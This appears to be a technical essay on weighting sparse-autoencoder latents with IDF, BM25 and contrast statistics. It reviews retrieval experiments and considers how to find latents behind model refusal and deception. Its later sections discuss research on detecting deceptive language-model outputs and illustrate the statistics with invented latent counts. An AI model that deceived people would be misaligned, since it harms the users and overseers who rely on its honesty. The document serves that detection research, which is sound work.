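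For two occurrences in the longer document, the bracket is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 2 = 1.75$, and the fraction is $(2.2 \times 2)/(1.2 \times 1.75 + 2) = 1.07$. With $b = 1$, the fraction would be exactly 1.0, the same as for one occurrence in a document of average length. With $b = 0$, length would make no difference and the fraction would be 1.375.

The upper limit prevents a common word from outweighing a rare one by repetition. With the Cranfield weights of 0.47 for "flow" and 6.06 for a word found in three documents, TF-IDF would rank a document with 13 mentions of "flow" above one with one mention of the rare word. Under BM25 with the same IDFs, "flow" contributes at most 1.04. Another common way to dampen repetition is to take the logarithm of the count, which slows the growth but sets no limit.

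### How much counts and length contribute

Robertson and Walker tested the parts separately on about 743,000 TREC documents with 50 queries, each in a short and a long version. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the ranking. For these results, $k_1$ is 1, and repeated words in the query get no extra weight.

| Scoring method | Short queries (about 30 words) | Long queries (about 81 words) |
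|---|---|---|
| Number of matching words | 0.142 | 0.035 |
| IDF | 0.199 | 0.085 |
| IDF and saturating counts | 0.214 | 0.074 |
| IDF, saturating counts and full length correction | 0.300 | 0.263 |

Counts alone helped only slightly on short queries and made results worse on long ones. Nearly all the improvement came from correcting the counts for document length, which Robertson and Walker attribute to the very large variation in length in this collection. If all the documents were the same length, the last two methods would rank them identically.

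Saturation mattered too. On the short queries, with full length correction, average precision was 0.199 at $k_1 = 0$, where only presence counts, and 0.303 at $k_1 = 2$. It fell to 0.179 at $k_1 = 50$, where the curve is almost straight for ordinary counts, so crediting every repetition nearly in full was worse than ignoring repetition.

Moving from full to partial length correction brought a smaller gain. Robertson and colleagues wrote that BM25 seemed to give slightly better results but added another parameter to guess. The theory does not determine the parameter values. Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of $k_1$ between 1.2 and 2 and of $b$ between 0.5 and 0.8 work reasonably well in many circumstances, but the best values depend on the documents and queries. Tuning them properly requires queries with known relevant documents, which a developer looking for a rare behaviour may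 not have.

The length correction can also penalize long documents too much. At the default settings, one occurrence in a document 50 times the average length adds only 0.05 of the term's IDF to the score, hardly more than no occurrence. Lv and Zhai (2011), in *Lower-Bounding Term Frequency Normalization*, found that on a collection of web pages BM25 retrieved very long documents much less often than their chance of being relevant justified. Their variant, BM25+, adds a constant to the fraction whenever the term occurs, so that every match raises the score by at least a minimum amount.

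### Negative weights

The original BM25 uses the version of IDF that goes negative for terms found in more than half of the documents, and repeating such a term increases the penalty. In a Cranfield document of average length, one mention of "flow" lowers the score by 1.35, and ten mentions lower it by about 2.7.

Most implementations use a different IDF to avoid this. Lucene adds 1 inside the logarithm:

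$$\log\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right) = \log\frac{N+1}{n+0.5}$$

This is always positive and gives "flow" a weight of 0.48. ATIRE, another search engine, goes back to $\log(N/n)$, which gives 0.47 and reaches zero only for a term found in every document. BM25+ uses $\log\frac{N+1}{n}$, which also gives 0.48.

The choice seems to make little difference in document search. Kamphuis and colleagues compared eight variants of BM25, including these, on three news collections and found no significant differences in the quality of the results. On one collection, average precision ranged only from 0.252 to 0.257. They still suggest using a variant without negative scores. The differences are probably small partly because search engines usually discard words such as "the" beforehand, so few query terms occur in more than half of the documents. There is no ready-made list of latents to discard,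 and Clavié and colleagues found that some of theirs fire on a very large share of documents, so the choice could matter more for latents.

### Counts and the choice of terms

Like IDF, BM25 only weights terms that are already in the query. Robertson and colleagues at City also tested whether term counts could help choose new ones. Their usual method ranked candidate terms by offer weight, a formula that includes the number of relevant documents containing the term. They tried replacing that number with the term's total occurrences in those documents, because they reasoned that a good term should appear often in relevant documents as well as in many of them. Neither this version nor an average of the two showed any advantage. They suspected that the new version overvalued high counts.

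Another experiment chose terms without using relevance labels. The system ran a first search with BM25, treated the top 30 documents as relevant, and added the terms with the highest offer weights to the query. Average precision over 50 queries rose from 0.302 to 0.333. For a query on international terrorism, the added words included "threat", which appeared in 15 of the top 30 documents and 15,433 documents in the whole collection, and "counterterror", which appeared in 6 of the top 30 and 148 in the whole collection. "Counterterror" had nearly twice the relevance weight, but "threat" ranked higher because more of the top documents contained it.

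This suggests that when labelled examples are scarce, we could find candidate latents by running a rough search and checking which latents are common in the results. But Robertson and Zaragoza warn that the method tends to fail on difficult queries, where the first results are poor. A search for deceptive outputs could easily be one of these, since it might return mostly text about deception.

### Additional assumptions

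BM25 inherits most of IDF's assumptions and adds several of its own. The two-Poisson model treats a count as the number of times an event happened, where each position in a document has a small, fixed chance of containing the word, whatever the other positions contain. A latent's activation value measures strength on a continuous scale, and adding up its values over a document does not produce a count. The appropriate $k_1$ also depends on the scale of the values. Doubling every activation has the same effect on saturation as halving $k_1$, so a setting that suits word counts has no particular justification for activations. If a latent stays active through a whole sentence because of one idea, twenty active tokens may be evidence of only one event.

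The model also assumes that a document either is or is not about a term's concept, and that each term has its own topic. Robertson and Zaragoza describe this as very simple. It cannot represent a document that is only slightly about a concept, or several terms that indicate the same topic.

The length correction assumes that longer documents are partly wordier and partly broader in scope, and that a single value of $b$ can represent this mix for the whole collection. If broader scope is the main reason for the extra length, it may be better to divide long documents into passages. Robertson and colleagues tried scoring each document by its best passage when that scored higher than the whole document, but average precision rose only from 0.337 to 0.345. The gain was larger when they had also added terms to the query, and they could not explain why.

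Clavié and colleagues propose a further condition, that term frequencies should be distributed roughly as they are in natural language. Under Zipf's law, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on, which leaves a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. The derivation of BM25 does not require this distribution, but the formula is useful only if some terms are rarer than others. If every term occurred in the same number of documents, IDF would be the same for all of them and would not affect the ranking.

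Their latents roughly follow this pattern, and BM25 works well on them. It works much less well on the output of SPLADE, a family of search models trained to assign weights to vocabulary words. That output lacks the very common terms found in natural language, and Clavié and colleagues attribute the difference in performance to the shape of the distribution. But SPLADE's weights are also trained for a different scoring rule, the dot product of the query and document weights, so the distribution may be only part of the reason.

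## Applying IDF and BM25 to a model's features

IDF and BM25 can weight anything that occurs in documents, not just words. To apply them to a language model, researchers treat each latent as a term. They must also decide what to treat as a document, when a latent occurs in it, and how to convert activation values into a term count. Depending on these decisions, the same latent's weight can be very high or almost zero.

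### Terms, documents and counts

| In document search | With latents |
|---|---|
| Term | A latent |
| Document | A window of tokens, a response or a whole conversation |
| The document contains the term | The latent's activation exceeds a threshold on at least one token |
| Term count | The latent's activations, combined over the document's tokens |
| Document length | The number of tokens, or the sum of all activations |
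| Query | The latents active on a query text |

Longer documents raise every latent's document frequency, because a latent has to fire only once to count as present. Take a latent that fires on one token in 2,048, the average in the dictionary that Clavié and colleagues trained. If its firings were independent of one another, its IDF would depend on the document like this:

| Document | Chance that the latent fires at least once | IDF (base 2) |
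|---|---|---|
| A single token | 0.05% | 11.0 |
| A 100-token window | 4.8% | 4.4 |
| A 500-token response | 22% | 2.2 |
| A 5,000-token conversation | 91% | 0.1 |

Real latents are more clustered than this, since they tend to fire repeatedly in texts on their subject and rarely elsewhere. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (Han, Park and Seo, 2026) applied BM25 to the latents of an image model, and its figures give some idea of the difference. The paper's SAE has 18,432 latents, of which 16 are active on each of an image's 729 patches. If the patches were independent, about 47% of the latents would fire somewhere in a typical image, but the actual share was about 17%.

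IDF also gives zero weight to any latent that fires on text shared by every document. For example, if all of a chatbot's conversations start with the same developer instructions, and those instructions mention refusing harmful requests, latents related to refusal could have a document frequency of 100% and an IDF of zero. Counting activations only on the model's responses would avoid this problem.

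A latent's IDF also depends on the threshold for counting it as active. If a latent has some activation in 400 of 1,000 responses but exceeds 1 in only 20 of them, its IDF is 1.3 with a threshold of zero and 5.6 with a threshold of 1. SAEs come with a threshold of some kind, but researchers can add a stricter one. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) used one cutoff for all latents, based on the average value of the k-th largest activation, and set activations below it to zero.

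If too many latents count as active, IDF stops distinguishing between them. Han and colleagues showed this by searching for photographs of the same bird species with a smaller dictionary of 4,608 latents. The first result was correct 51% of the time with 16 latents active per patch, 40% with 64, and 4% with 128. They attribute the drop at 128 to nearly every latent firing somewhere in nearly every image, which makes nearly every IDF close to zero.

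Researchers can calculate a latent's count in a document as the sum, average or maximum of its activations there. All three are positive whenever the latent fires, so the choice affects only the latent's weight within a document, not its document frequency or IDF. Clavié and colleagues found that the maximum gave slightly but consistently worse search results than the sum, probably because it ignores repeated weaker activations. The average is the sum divided by the number of tokens, so it already fully corrects for document length.

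Han and colleagues describe summing activations as mathematically equivalent to counting words, and conclude that the theory behind BM25 carries over directly. That seems too strong, because one token with an activation of 4 gives the same sum as four tokens with an activation of 1, whereas the word counts would be 1 and 4. Clavié and colleagues take the square root of each sum to reduce the influence of large values. This doesn't change document frequency, because the square root of a positive number is still positive.

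Their default $k_1$ is 8, compared with 1.2 for words in Lucene. At that setting, in a document of average length, a latent whose activations sum to 100 counts five times as much as one whose activations sum to 1. Without the square root it would count 8.3 times as much.

### Searching documents by their latents

Clavié and colleagues trained SAEs on the final-layer activations of retrievers, which are models that turn texts into vectors so that a search engine can compare a query's vector with those of the documents. They left the retrievers unchanged and trained the SAEs on activations from ordinary web text, without relevance labels. To run a search, they pass each token of the query and the documents through the SAE, add up the activations, take square roots and apply BM25. They also multiply each latent's BM25 weight by its activation on the query, so latents weakly active on the query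 count for less.

They tested this on BEIR, a standard set of 15 search datasets. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents rank closer to the top of the first ten results.

| Model | The model's own scoring | BM25 on its latents |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT, without training for search | – | 0.245 |

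Ordinary BM25 on words scored 0.419. Contriever and Nomic compress each text into a single vector, and BM25 on their latents did at least as well as comparing those vectors. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token, and comparing texts token by token worked better than BM25 on its latents. BM25 did poorly on the latents of BERT, a general language model, which suggests that the useful structure came from the retrievers' training rather than from the SAE or BM25.

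The gain for Nomic is too small to mean much, especially since the BM25 settings were tuned for the test datasets. Clavié and colleagues also report results for Nomic at default settings on 14 of the 15 datasets. These average 0.527, slightly below the 0.530 that Nomic's own scoring achieves on the same datasets.

The improvement was much larger on LIMIT, a benchmark that is easy for word matching but very hard for models that use one vector per text. Contriever's own scoring ranked 2.7% of the relevant documents in the top 20, while BM25 on its latents ranked 51% in the top 20. Contriever's token activations must therefore contain a lot of information that its single vector loses. Word-based BM25 still did far better, with 95%.

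It is hard to tell how much of this is due to IDF. On five of the BEIR datasets, Nomic's latents scored 0.582 with BM25 but only 0.381 with a plain dot product of the query and document activations. However, the dot product leaves out saturation and length correction as well as IDF. SPLADE, whose output lacks very common terms, scored higher with the dot product (0.568) than with BM25 (0.455).

Clavié and colleagues found an especially pronounced group of very common latents and tried deleting the most common ones, as Spärck Jones had done with words. Removing the top 1%, or 327 latents, lowered the search score on MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, by only 1.0%. Removing the top 5% lowered it by 4.7%, and removing the top 10% lowered it by 8.3%. The few hundred most common latents were therefore nearly useless for telling documents apart, but the next few thousand were still helpful.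 A developer who discarded all common latents before looking for a behaviour could likewise lose useful ones.

Most of these latents concern what a text is about, as one would expect from models trained to find documents. Clavié and colleagues labeled them all using Google's Gemini 3 Pro and found that more than half represent broad topics, such as archaeology, about a third represent particular words, such as "bridge", and the remaining tenth represent narrower concepts, such as buying something. A chat model might have more latents related to its own conduct, but these experiments did not include one.

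In the image results of Han and colleagues, IDF also mostly separates a few very common latents from all the others. Across seven image collections, fewer than 2% of the latents in use fired on more than half of the images, while at least 96% fired on fewer than about one in seven. When the researchers kept only the 16 strongest latents for each image, BM25 and a plain dot product gave nearly the same results on most collections. BM25 alone was less accurate than the image model's own scoring. On the bird photographs, BM25's first result was correct 47% of the time, compared with 77% for the image model's. The researchers therefore recommend using BM25 to make a shortlist and the image model to rank it.

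### An abstract latent and a specific one

Park and colleagues give an example of how IDF changes the latent activations of a single text. They trained an SAE on the vectors that a retriever called SimLM produces for the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO. SimLM produces one vector per passage, so each latent has one activation value for the whole passage. The table shows some of these values, before and after multiplication by IDF, for a passage that lists prices and incomes in the United States in the 1960s. The right-hand column gives the document frequency that each change implies, assuming IDF uses the natural logarithm.

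| Latent | Activation | Activation × IDF | Implied share of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8033: definitions and distinctions between concepts | 4.943 | 0.00 | Nearly all |
| 8983: financial and social benchmarks around 1960 | 0.903 | 5.801 | 1 in 600 |
| 3486: factual, encyclopedic prose | 0.555 | 0.981 | 1 in 6 |
| 20216: culture and fashion in the 1960s and 70s | 0.296 | 1.583 | 1 in 210 |
| 21047: income in financial and economic contexts | 0.256 | 1.623 | 1 in 570 |

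Before weighting, the abstract latent about definitions was more than five times as strong as any other in the table. After weighting, it disappeared, and the latent for financial benchmarks around 1960, which describes the passage much better, came first. Park and colleagues report that common latents in this SAE tend to be abstract and harder to interpret.

They also tested whether people could use the weighted latents. Given descriptions of a passage's latents and their IDF-weighted strengths, six graduate students picked the right passage from a set of ten 94% of the time. The test didn't include unweighted strengths, so it does not show how much IDF helped. In a search test on MS MARCO, a BM25-like formula with IDF scored 0.343 with the smaller of two indexes, compared with 0.274 for unweighted activations. With the larger index, the scores were 0.368 and 0.316. As in the Latent Terms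 comparison, the unweighted version also lacked the other parts of BM25.

In this example, IDF highlighted the passage's subject. That works well for search but could be a problem for someone studying behaviour. Suppose a developer wants to know why a model refused to explain how to pick a lock. If the background corpus contains many refusals but few texts about locks, IDF will give more weight to the latents for locks, and the refusal latents might well rank lower.

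### Matching the same thing in different notations

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about IDF itself. Its method, SAE-IDF, matches items in one system to their counterparts in another without needing examples of correct matches. For example, the same mathematical problem looks very different in Lean 4 and Metamath, two languages for computer-checkable proofs, and the same type of building may have different names in two databases.

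A language model reads each item, usually with some context, such as examples of the type of building. The SAE then encodes the model's activations on the item's own tokens. For each latent $i$, the method averages the activations to get $a_i(s)$ for item $s$ and multiplies the result by IDF:

$$w_i(s) = a_i(s) \times \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+n_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items in a reference collection and $n_i$ is the number of those on which the latent fires. The order of the steps matters. When Yang and colleagues averaged the model's activations before applying the SAE, they lost latents that fire on only part of an item.

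The similarity of two items is the cosine of the angle between their weighted vectors:

$$\cos(s,t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(s)\,w_i(t)}{\|w(s)\|\,\|w(t)\|}$$

Both vectors include the IDF weights, so each latent's IDF is squared in the sum. A latent that fires on one item in 16 has an IDF of about 4, and one that fires on half of all items has an IDF of about 1. At equal activations, the rarer latent therefore contributes 16 times as much to the similarity. In BM25, which applies IDF only once, it would contribute four times as much.

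Yang and colleagues ran 12 matching tasks on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared SAE-IDF with the model's own activations (the dense state). To test each ingredient separately, they also used the SAE without IDF, and IDF with a random dictionary of the same size in place of the SAE's. The table shows some of the results for Gemma. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct counterpart always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

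| Task | SAE without IDF | Random dictionary with IDF | Dense state | SAE-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.095 | 0.146 | 0.210 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light, another proof language | 0.493 | 0.349 | 0.539 | 0.898 |
| Chinese terms to English terms | 0.404 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.754 |
| NELL to DBpedia, two databases of facts | 0.938 | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.976 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.449 | 0.417 | 0.454 | 0.464 |

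SAE-IDF beat the dense state on every task with Gemma and on all but one with Llama. Neither the SAE nor IDF was enough alone. The SAE without IDF was worse than the dense state in 15 of 18 comparisons, and a random dictionary with IDF was worse on every task. The random dictionary is an imperfect control because its active latents were spread less evenly across tokens than the SAE's, though the average number per token was similar. Still, the differences are large, and the comparison with and without IDF changes only the weighting.

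The unweighted SAE does badly because a few latents fire on almost everything. One of them, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of the tokens in the Pile, a large collection of general text. When the task was to match the Chinese word for "fee" with "fee for conference", this latent supplied 53% of the unweighted similarity, and the right answer ranked 40th. With IDF, a latent for fees and payments supplied 88% of the similarity, and the right answer ranked first. Across ten tasks, latents active on more than 1% of Pile tokens supplied 56% to 91% of the similarity in correct matches without IDF, but at most 6% with it.

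The rarest latents did not always contribute most of the weighted similarity. For names in databases and in different human languages, around 90% of it came from latents active on fewer than 0.1% of Pile tokens. For mathematical problems, only about 30% came from these latents, and roughly two-thirds came from medium-frequency latents, active on between 0.1% and 1% of tokens. This fits Church and Gale's conjecture about keywords of medium frequency.

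IDF also cannot separate two candidates that share the same rare latents. For example, SAE-IDF matched the Chinese term for "has first name" with "has name" because the term shared the same strongest latent with both candidates.

The method adds little on the programming task. Versions of the same program in different languages often keep the same names for variables and functions, so simple word matching already works well. TF-IDF on the words scored 0.468, slightly more than SAE-IDF's 0.464. The pool of candidates includes the query program itself, which gives every method an easy correct answer. Even with that program excluded, SAE-IDF led the dense state by only 0.01 to 0.02. With Llama, SAE-IDF did slightly worse than the dense state, at 0.442 compared with 0.451.

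### The choice of background corpus

The results also depend heavily on the texts used to count document frequency. For most tasks, Yang and colleagues counted on the items being matched, which gave the score of 0.661 on Metamath. Counting instead on 3,000 theorems from Metamath's own library lowered the score to 0.588, although the equivalent change made no real difference for HOL Light (0.906 compared with 0.898). Using activation frequencies from the Pile lowered the Metamath score to 0.190, which is worse than using no SAE at all. The Pile figures are shares of tokens rather than documents, so the corpus is not the only difference. Still, Yang and colleagues give the plausible explanation that a latent can be rare in general text and yet fire on nearly every item in a specialised collection.

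A chat model's latents for polite openings, bullet points or the start of the assistant's turn may be rare on web text but fire in almost every response. With web text as the background corpus, these latents would probably get high weights whether or not the model was refusing or deceiving anyone. Ordinary responses from the same model would be a better background corpus.

The number of active latents mattered less here than in the image experiments. Yang and colleagues tried SAEs that averaged 11 to 276 active latents per token, and the HOL Light score stayed between 0.89 and 0.91. Even 276 is only 0.2% of the 131,072 latents in their dictionary, whereas 2.8% of latents (128 of 4,608) were active on each patch in the image experiment that failed.

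### Tests on refusal and deception

All of these experiments rank or match texts, and in each one a query or a counterpart text determines which latents are relevant. The latent for fees matters because the Chinese word activates it, and IDF only increases its share. None of the experiments tests which latents drive a model's behaviour. In matches between mathematical problems, half of the similarity typically came from 15 to 21 latents, so a few badly chosen weights would do little harm. If a developer picks a single latent to steer, one bad weight could lead to the wrong choice.

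The experiments give good evidence that IDF, with a suitable background corpus, can remove latents that fire on nearly everything. This could shorten a list of candidate latents for a behaviour. The experiments give much less evidence that, among the remaining latents, the rarer ones are more useful.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether IDF or BM25 can find the latents behind refusal or deception. Researchers who look for these latents usually rely on examples of the behaviour. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for refusal latents by selecting those that fire often and strongly on the tokens of a refusal to explain how to hack into a computer. *REINS* (2026) compares steering methods that choose latents by their difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts, or by their correlation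 with the desired behaviour.

Work on deception has sometimes favoured common latents. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, and ranks deception-related latents by how many of 100 cases they occur in. The top two are "Obscuring information", with 95 cases, and "Negation and inability", with 91. IDF computed on those same cases would reverse the ranking. IDF computed on ordinary responses might not, because a latent can fire in nearly every deceptive case and still be rare elsewhere. The counts do not show whether these latents are rare in ordinary responses.

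*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) comes closest to a test for deception. It compares SAE latents with dense activations as inputs to probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to recognise deception from labelled examples. For Gemma-2-27B, the latents gave no clear improvement and usually did about the same or slightly worse. IDF might not change this much, even though it made a large difference to matching, because a probe already learns a weight for each latent from the labels, whereas IDF estimates the weights from rarity.

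A direct test would be fairly easy for refusal. Researchers could rank the latents active on a set of refusals by their average activation, and again by average activation multiplied by IDF, counting document frequency on the same model's ordinary responses. They could then ablate the top latents from each list separately and see which ablation stops more refusals. For deception, they would first need a set of outputs they could confidently label as deceptive.

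## Rarity compared with association with a behaviour

IDF needs no labels. With even a modest set of labelled examples, a developer can more directly compare each latent's activity on the target set (the texts labelled as showing the behaviour) with its activity elsewhere. Scores based on this comparison, called contrast scores, often rank latents differently from IDF. When counts are small, some contrast scores are misleadingly high for latents that fired on an example of the behaviour by chance.

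### Rarity, specificity, coverage and association

Suppose that a developer has 100,000 responses from a model and knows that 100 of them are deceptive. Four properties of a latent are easy to confuse:

- Rarity is how few of the 100,000 responses the latent fires on.
- Specificity is how far the latent fires only on deceptive responses, measured here as the deceptive share of the responses it fires on.
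- Coverage is the share of the deceptive responses that the latent fires on.
- Association is how far the number of deceptive responses it fires on exceeds the number expected if the latent had nothing to do with deception.

Five invented latents show how these come apart:

| Latent | Responses it fires on | Deceptive ones among them | Expected by chance | Specificity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
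| A | 90,000 | 95 | 90 | 0.1% | 95% |
| B | 500 | 60 | 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0% | 0% |
| D | 8,000 | 80 | 8 | 1% | 80% |
| E | 3 | 1 | 0.003 | 33% | 1% |

C is very rare and has no visible connection with deception. A has the best coverage, but only because it fires on nearly everything. E has the highest specificity, but this is based on three responses. Only B and D have solid evidence of an association with deception.

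In medicine, "specificity" has a slightly different meaning. It is the share of healthy people who test negative. C would score 99.995% by that measure because it rarely fires. For rare behaviours, the share of firings that are correct is more informative.

How often a latent fires limits its specificity. If only 100 responses are deceptive, a latent that fires on 8,000 responses can have a specificity of at most 1.25%. A highly specific latent for a rare behaviour must therefore be rare itself, which is the sound part of the case for rarity weighting. But a rare latent need not be specific to that behaviour, because a dictionary also contains rare latents for other uncommon subjects.

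### Ranking the five latents

The table ranks the latents by IDF, by Robertson and Spärck Jones's relevance weight, and by the difference between each latent's firing rates on deceptive and honest responses. The logarithms are natural.

| Latent | IDF | Relevance weight | Difference in firing rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.66 | 5.0 |
| B | 5.30 | 5.82 | 59.6 |
| C | 9.90 | 4.50 | −0.005 |
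| D | 2.53 | 3.82 | 72.1 |
| E | 10.41 | 6.40 | 1.0 |
| Order | E, C, B, D, A | E, B, C, D, A | D, B, A, E, C |

IDF ranks the two latents with the least evidence highest. The relevance weight uses the labels, but it still ranks E first and ranks C, which never fired on a deceptive response, above D, which fired on 80.

C's position comes from smoothing, which adds 0.5 to each count in the formula. This counts as half a hit for C, so its log odds of firing on a deceptive response are −5.30. Its log odds of firing on an honest response are −9.81, because C is so rare. The relevance weight is the difference, 4.50. In this collection, any latent that fires on fewer than about 495 responses gets a positive weight even if none of those responses are deceptive.

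Smoothing matters much less for E, which would score 6.22 without it. E fired about 500 times as often on deceptive responses (1%) as on honest ones (0.002%). The formula does not account for the fact that this ratio depends entirely on one response.

The difference in firing rates gives low scores to C and E but has the opposite bias. It ranks D above B because D fires on 20 more deceptive responses, even though it also fires on 7,480 more honest ones. The subtraction gives equal weight to one percentage point of each group, although that is one deceptive response and 999 honest ones. This may not matter for a shortlist, but as a detector B would produce about seven false alarms for each deceptive response it caught, compared with 99 for D.

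### Hits by chance

A single hit like E's is weak evidence when a developer has searched thousands of latents. Suppose 10,000 latents are unrelated to deception and each fires on three of the 100,000 responses. The chance that at least one of a latent's three responses is deceptive is $1 - 0.999^3$, or about 0.3%, so about 30 of the 10,000 will hit a deceptive response by chance. Nearly all of these will have exactly E's counts, so they will outrank B on the relevance weight. Two hits out of three would be much stronger evidence, since the expected number of latents with two hits by chance is only 0.03.

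This is the multiple-comparison problem, which researchers who count words have long faced. In *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, Moore looked for English and French words that translate each other in 500,000 pairs of sentences from Canadian parliamentary debates. An English word and a French word that each occur only once have a one in 500,000 chance of landing in the same sentence pair by chance. There were 391 million ways to pair such words, so chance alone should have produced about 782 matches. The collection contained 19,312, so Moore estimated that about 4% of them were due to chance.

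A developer could make the same comparison for latents. If 35 of the 10,000 latents that fire on three responses had fired on a deceptive one, nearly all of those matches would probably be due to chance. If 300 had, about nine in ten would reflect a real association with deception. The comparison shows whether the rarest latents are worth reading, but not which ones have a real association.

Very common latents also produce misleading results, but on a different score, the difference in firing rates. Out of 1,000 latents that fire on 90% of responses regardless of deception, about 58 will fire on at least 95 of the 100 deceptive responses and so equal or beat A. That score would rank all of them above E and above any real but narrow latent that fires on only four of the deceptive responses.

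All of these calculations assume that the responses are independent, but real test sets are often built from a few scenarios. If most of the deceptive responses came from an assistant selling insurance, latents for insurance would be strongly associated with deception, and no correction for chance would remove that association.

### Minimum counts, priors and likelihood ratios

The simplest remedy is to ignore latents that fire on too few responses. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, object that such thresholds usually just shift the problem to items slightly above the cutoff. Their example is a published list of the baby names that best signal educated parents. The list left out names with fewer than ten occurrences, and the names at the top probably occurred ten times or only slightly more.

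The same thing happens with latents. If the minimum is ten responses, about 100 out of 10,000 unrelated latents that fire on exactly ten will have one deceptive response among them by chance. Each of these latents gets a relevance weight of 5.07, which is still above D's. A minimum number of deceptive responses works better. Requiring five would remove C and E, but also any latent for a form of deception that appears only three or four times in the data.

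Monroe and colleagues looked for words that distinguished Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. Ranking words by the difference in usage rates produced lists full of "to", "the" and "of". Ranking them by log-odds ratio produced obscure words such as "bankruptcy", which came up because of one amendment to a bankruptcy bill. Deleting common words beforehand would have removed "her", which plainly matters in this debate.

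They also tried TF-IDF, treating each party's speeches as one large document. The usual version gives a weight of zero to every word that both parties used, so the top of the list contained only words used by one party. Scores from a version without the logarithm had a correlation of 0.997 with the difference in rates. Anyone applying IDF to latents should therefore count over individual responses instead of pooling the deceptive and honest ones into two large documents.

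One of the methods they recommend combines a better form of smoothing with a correction for uncertainty. In place of a fixed 0.5, it adds a count proportional to how common the word is overall. Adapted to latents, with $n$, $N$, $r$ and $R$ as in the relevance weight, the score is

$$\delta = \log\frac{r+a}{(R-r)+(a_0-a)} - \log\frac{(n-r)+a}{(N-R-n+r)+(a_0-a)}, \qquad a = a_0\,\frac{n}{N}$$

Here $a_0$, the strength of the prior, is the number of imaginary responses added to each group. The latent fires on these responses at its usual overall rate. With $a_0 = 100$, C gets an extra 0.005 of a hit instead of 0.5, and its score falls from 4.50 to −0.69.

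The prior does little to lower E's score, which is still higher than B's (5.53 compared with 4.59). Monroe and colleagues therefore divide $\delta$ by its standard error, which is approximately the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four quantities in the two fractions. The standard error is 0.16 for B and 1.23 for E, where it is larger mainly because $r + a$ is barely more than 1. Dividing gives z-scores of 28.4 for B and 4.5 for E.

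In the Senate speeches, these changes moved "the", "you" and "not" out of the top 20 Republican words and brought in "alive", "infant" and "brutal". Monroe and colleagues had no correct list to compare the results with, so their evidence for the changes is that the new words look more sensible.

Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, had warned that tests based on the normal distribution fail for rare events, and proposed a likelihood ratio instead. It compares how well two explanations fit the counts. One allows the latent to fire at different rates on deceptive and honest responses, and the other assumes a single rate for both:

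$$G^2 = 2\left[\ell(p_1, r, R) + \ell(p_2, n-r, N-R) - \ell(p, r, R) - \ell(p, n-r, N-R)\right]$$

In this formula, $\ell(p,k,m) = k\log p + (m-k)\log(1-p)$ is the log-likelihood of $k$ firings in $m$ responses. The firing rates are $p_1 = r/R$ for deceptive responses, $p_2 = (n-r)/(N-R)$ for honest ones and $p = n/N$ overall.

Dunning tested the formula by looking for associated pairs of adjacent words in about 32,000 words of text from a Swiss bank. The pairs ranked highest by the traditional chi-squared test each occurred only once, and one contained a spelling mistake. The likelihood ratio gave high ranks to pairs such as "the Swiss", which occurred 110 times. Of the 2,693 pairs, only 11 were common enough for the chi-squared test to be valid, and all 11 contained "the".

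Similarly, a latent that fired on a single response, which happened to be deceptive, would get a chi-squared value of 999, higher than D's 705, but a likelihood ratio of 13.8, far below D's 308.

| Latent | Log-odds z-score with prior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| B | 28.4 | 509 |
| C | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| D | 15.5 | 308 |
| E | 4.5 | 10.0 |

Both methods rank the latents in the order B, D, E, A, C. The offer weight, which multiplies the relevance weight by the number of hits, is much simpler to calculate and also ranks B first and D second, with scores of 349 and 306.

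The z-scores are less reliable as measures of significance. E's z-score of 4.5 would normally mean that a result like this occurs by chance about three times in a million, but the true figure is three in a thousand. The likelihood ratio of 10.0 implies one or two in a thousand, which is much closer. Fisher's exact test needs no approximation, and Moore describes how to compute it for samples far larger than this one.

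None of these scores corrects for the number of latents searched. A standard correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so with 10,000 latents a 5% error rate becomes five in a million. E misses this threshold by a wide margin if the developer uses its exact probability, but would pass on its z-score. The developer can also choose latents on half of the deceptive responses and check them on the other half. E's single hit can be in only one half, so E could not pass both.

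### Contrast scores in use

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, combined a contrast score with a limit on frequency to find latents that show whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Each latent's separation score is the difference between the share of known names and the share of unknown names on which it fired.

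Two further steps made the search more specific. First, they took each latent's lowest score across the four types of name, to exclude latents related only to basketball. Taking the lowest score would also help with the insurance problem if a developer had deceptive responses from several scenarios and could score each scenario separately. Second, they removed every latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile. The separation score doesn't show whether a latent also fires on ordinary text, because it compares only known names with unknown ones.

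The top latents fired as expected on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, and steering with them changed how often a chat model declined to answer for lack of knowledge.

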